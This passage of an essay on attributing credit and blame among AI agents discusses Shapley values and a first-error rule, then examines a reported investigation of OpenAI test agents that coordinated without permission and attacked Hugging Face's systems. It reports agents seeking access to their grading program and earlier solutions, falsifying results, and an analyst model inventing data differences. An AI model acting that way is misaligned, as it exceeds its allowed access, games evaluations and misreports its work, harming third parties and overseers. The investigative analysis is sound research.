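Designers who want to train a team on its logs could combine the first-error rule with Shapley values. They would divide the credit for a success among all the agents by Shapley value, and assign all the blame for a failure to the agent that made the first decisive error.

Success and failure arguably call for different treatment. In a chain of five agents where each needs the previous one's work, success takes all five, but one mistake is enough for failure. Every agent after the mistake works from bad material, so their output is weak evidence of how well they work. Dividing the blame equally would punish four agents for one agent's error.

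Shapley blame treats agents symmetrically, but it doesn't divide the blame equally when only one of them made a mistake. It depends on how much the team would gain if each agent improved, and improving the others would gain nothing, so the agent that made the mistake gets all the blame. The first-error rule gives the same answer in this case, where it is most convincing, and it saves the work of estimating how the team would have done with each possible group of agents corrected.

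The two methods give different results when agents back each other up. In the earlier example, two workers each find the same fact 80% of the time, and each has a Shapley value of 0.48. The team fails in the 4% of runs in which both miss, and under the first-error rule the worker who acts first gets all the blame. If each failure carries a penalty of 1, that worker's average score falls to 0.44 while the other's stays at 0.48, although they are equally good. If they split the blame equally, each would average 0.46.

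A checker would benefit even more from this arrangement. It earns credit for the errors it catches, but when it misses one, the blame goes to whoever made the error. This may be tolerable in training, where the checker still has a reason to improve because it misses out on credit for errors it doesn't catch. It isn't a sound basis for a claim about responsibility, because whether an agent could have changed the result doesn't depend on whether the result was good or bad.

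### The agents in the Hugging Face incident

Benchmark failures involve a handful of agents and at most about 130 steps. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) shows what attribution is like on a far larger scale. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity test communicated without permission and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

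Each of these agents had its own task and its own score, and OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, so they were not formally a team with a shared reward. The investigators still had to use a joint record to make claims about individual agents. Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. They had more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' main message board, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning.

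About 1,200 agents used the message board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% took part, though some may have done so only briefly.

To check how complete its transcripts were, METR picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had produced each one. It concluded that the agents in the transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. The check is strong because it requires no judgement about what any agent intended.

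The 90% figure describes agents that were already cooperating with others. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and the transcripts came from those that had something to do with the board or the attack. The figure therefore doesn't estimate how likely an agent is to join when it first comes across such an opportunity.

The agents signed their messages with names they had chosen. METR was at first unsure whether each name belonged to one agent, and it mistook one name for a project phase. It could trace virtually any message to its author only on its third visit, when it had a fuller set of transcripts.

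That agent turned out to be an important coordinator. While it was active, it sent roughly 10% of all the assignments on the board, and other agents passed its assignments on. METR drew 30 agents at random and found that 9 had at some point received work that originated with this coordinator. With such a small sample, the true share could be from about 15% to 50%.

These numbers measure the coordinator's reach, but its contribution depends on what the others would have done without it. Several agents were pursuing the same projects before it assigned them, and it wasn't one of the main coordinators of the attack itself. The contribution of the agent that founded the main message board is similarly hard to judge. Other agents had started a different board about five hours earlier, so the group might well have found a way to communicate without the founder.

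Early on 12 July, all eleven agents that METR's analysis identified as the attack's most important coordinators stopped running, and activity dropped sharply. A large fraction of the ordinary participants stopped at about the same time, so the drop can't be attributed to the loss of the coordinators, just as a basketball regression can't separate the effects of two players who always leave the court together. The case therefore still lacks the removal test it needs.

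**Motives.** Written reasoning gives investigators evidence about motives that behaviour alone doesn't. METR had AI analysts read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and tag every motive they found. Of these, 97 wanted access to, or information about, the program that would grade their tasks, 89 wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts, 25 had been assigned to the work or were dividing it up with others, and 21 wanted to help their peers. Most agents must have had more than one tag, and a tag doesn't show that the agent would have stayed out without that motive. METR did not have time to check the classifications carefully.

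Some apparent altruism is also ambiguous. One agent with a large remaining budget agreed to end its own run for an experiment that might help the others. METR could not determine how the experiment went. The agent had reasoned that its own prospects might already be close to nothing. If it believed that, it had little to lose, so its agreement is weak evidence that it put the others' success above its own.

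A small fraction of the agents stayed focused on their own tasks, but METR noticed none that also encouraged others to take on the generally useful work. Most agents were ready to help, which is the opposite of the lazy agent's behaviour, and they had no shared reward that would explain it. One researcher observed that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, so their helpfulness may have been a habit from training, a response to what they took for instructions, or a preference for the group's success. Determining which was outside the scope of the investigation.

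The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so METR relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. It made mistakes that the researchers didn't catch for some time, such as leaving out a large amount of data and inventing differences between two sets of transcripts. It also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, its account didn't make clear that an agent's action was malicious and deceptive. Errors of this kind distort claims about which agent was responsible.

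About 5% of the agents in the attack were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that did the analysis. METR saw no sign that the model lied in its analysis, but could not rule this out. Most of the raw transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's activity, and at least 96 contained results that the agent had falsified, in what appeared to be small tests.

METR also had limited access. OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered, and the two sides agreed on seven questions. METR could request data but not search OpenAI's systems directly, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published account. METR says that nothing important to its conclusions was removed, except where the text says so. Most importantly for attribution, METR couldn't run the main model involved, so it couldn't test whether the same agent in the same position would still have joined without the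 message board, or with different messages on it.

About 95% of the agents in the attack were instances of one research model that OpenAI had not intended for release. These instances had the same parameters, so any difference in behaviour between two of them must have come from their tasks, budgets, timing, messages or chance. The coordinator described above had an unusually large budget, which may explain its role better than an inclination to lead.

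The 95% share alone doesn't show that the research model was more inclined to attack than GPT-5.6 Sol, because it may just have had more agents on the board. METR's main set of transcripts, which contains 1,074 agents of the research model and 122 of GPT-5.6 Sol, allows a rough correction. If 95% of some 700 attackers were agents of the research model, then about 62% of its agents on the board took part, compared with about 29% of GPT-5.6 Sol's. The inputs are rounded, and agents of the two models may have had different budgets or arrived at different times, so the result is a reason to run a controlled comparison but can't replace it.

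The transcripts also cannot show how the model came to behave this way. The Decoder reports that METR wants full investigations to cover whether misbehaviour can be traced to particular training runs that reinforced it, and expects such an investigation to take weeks or months.
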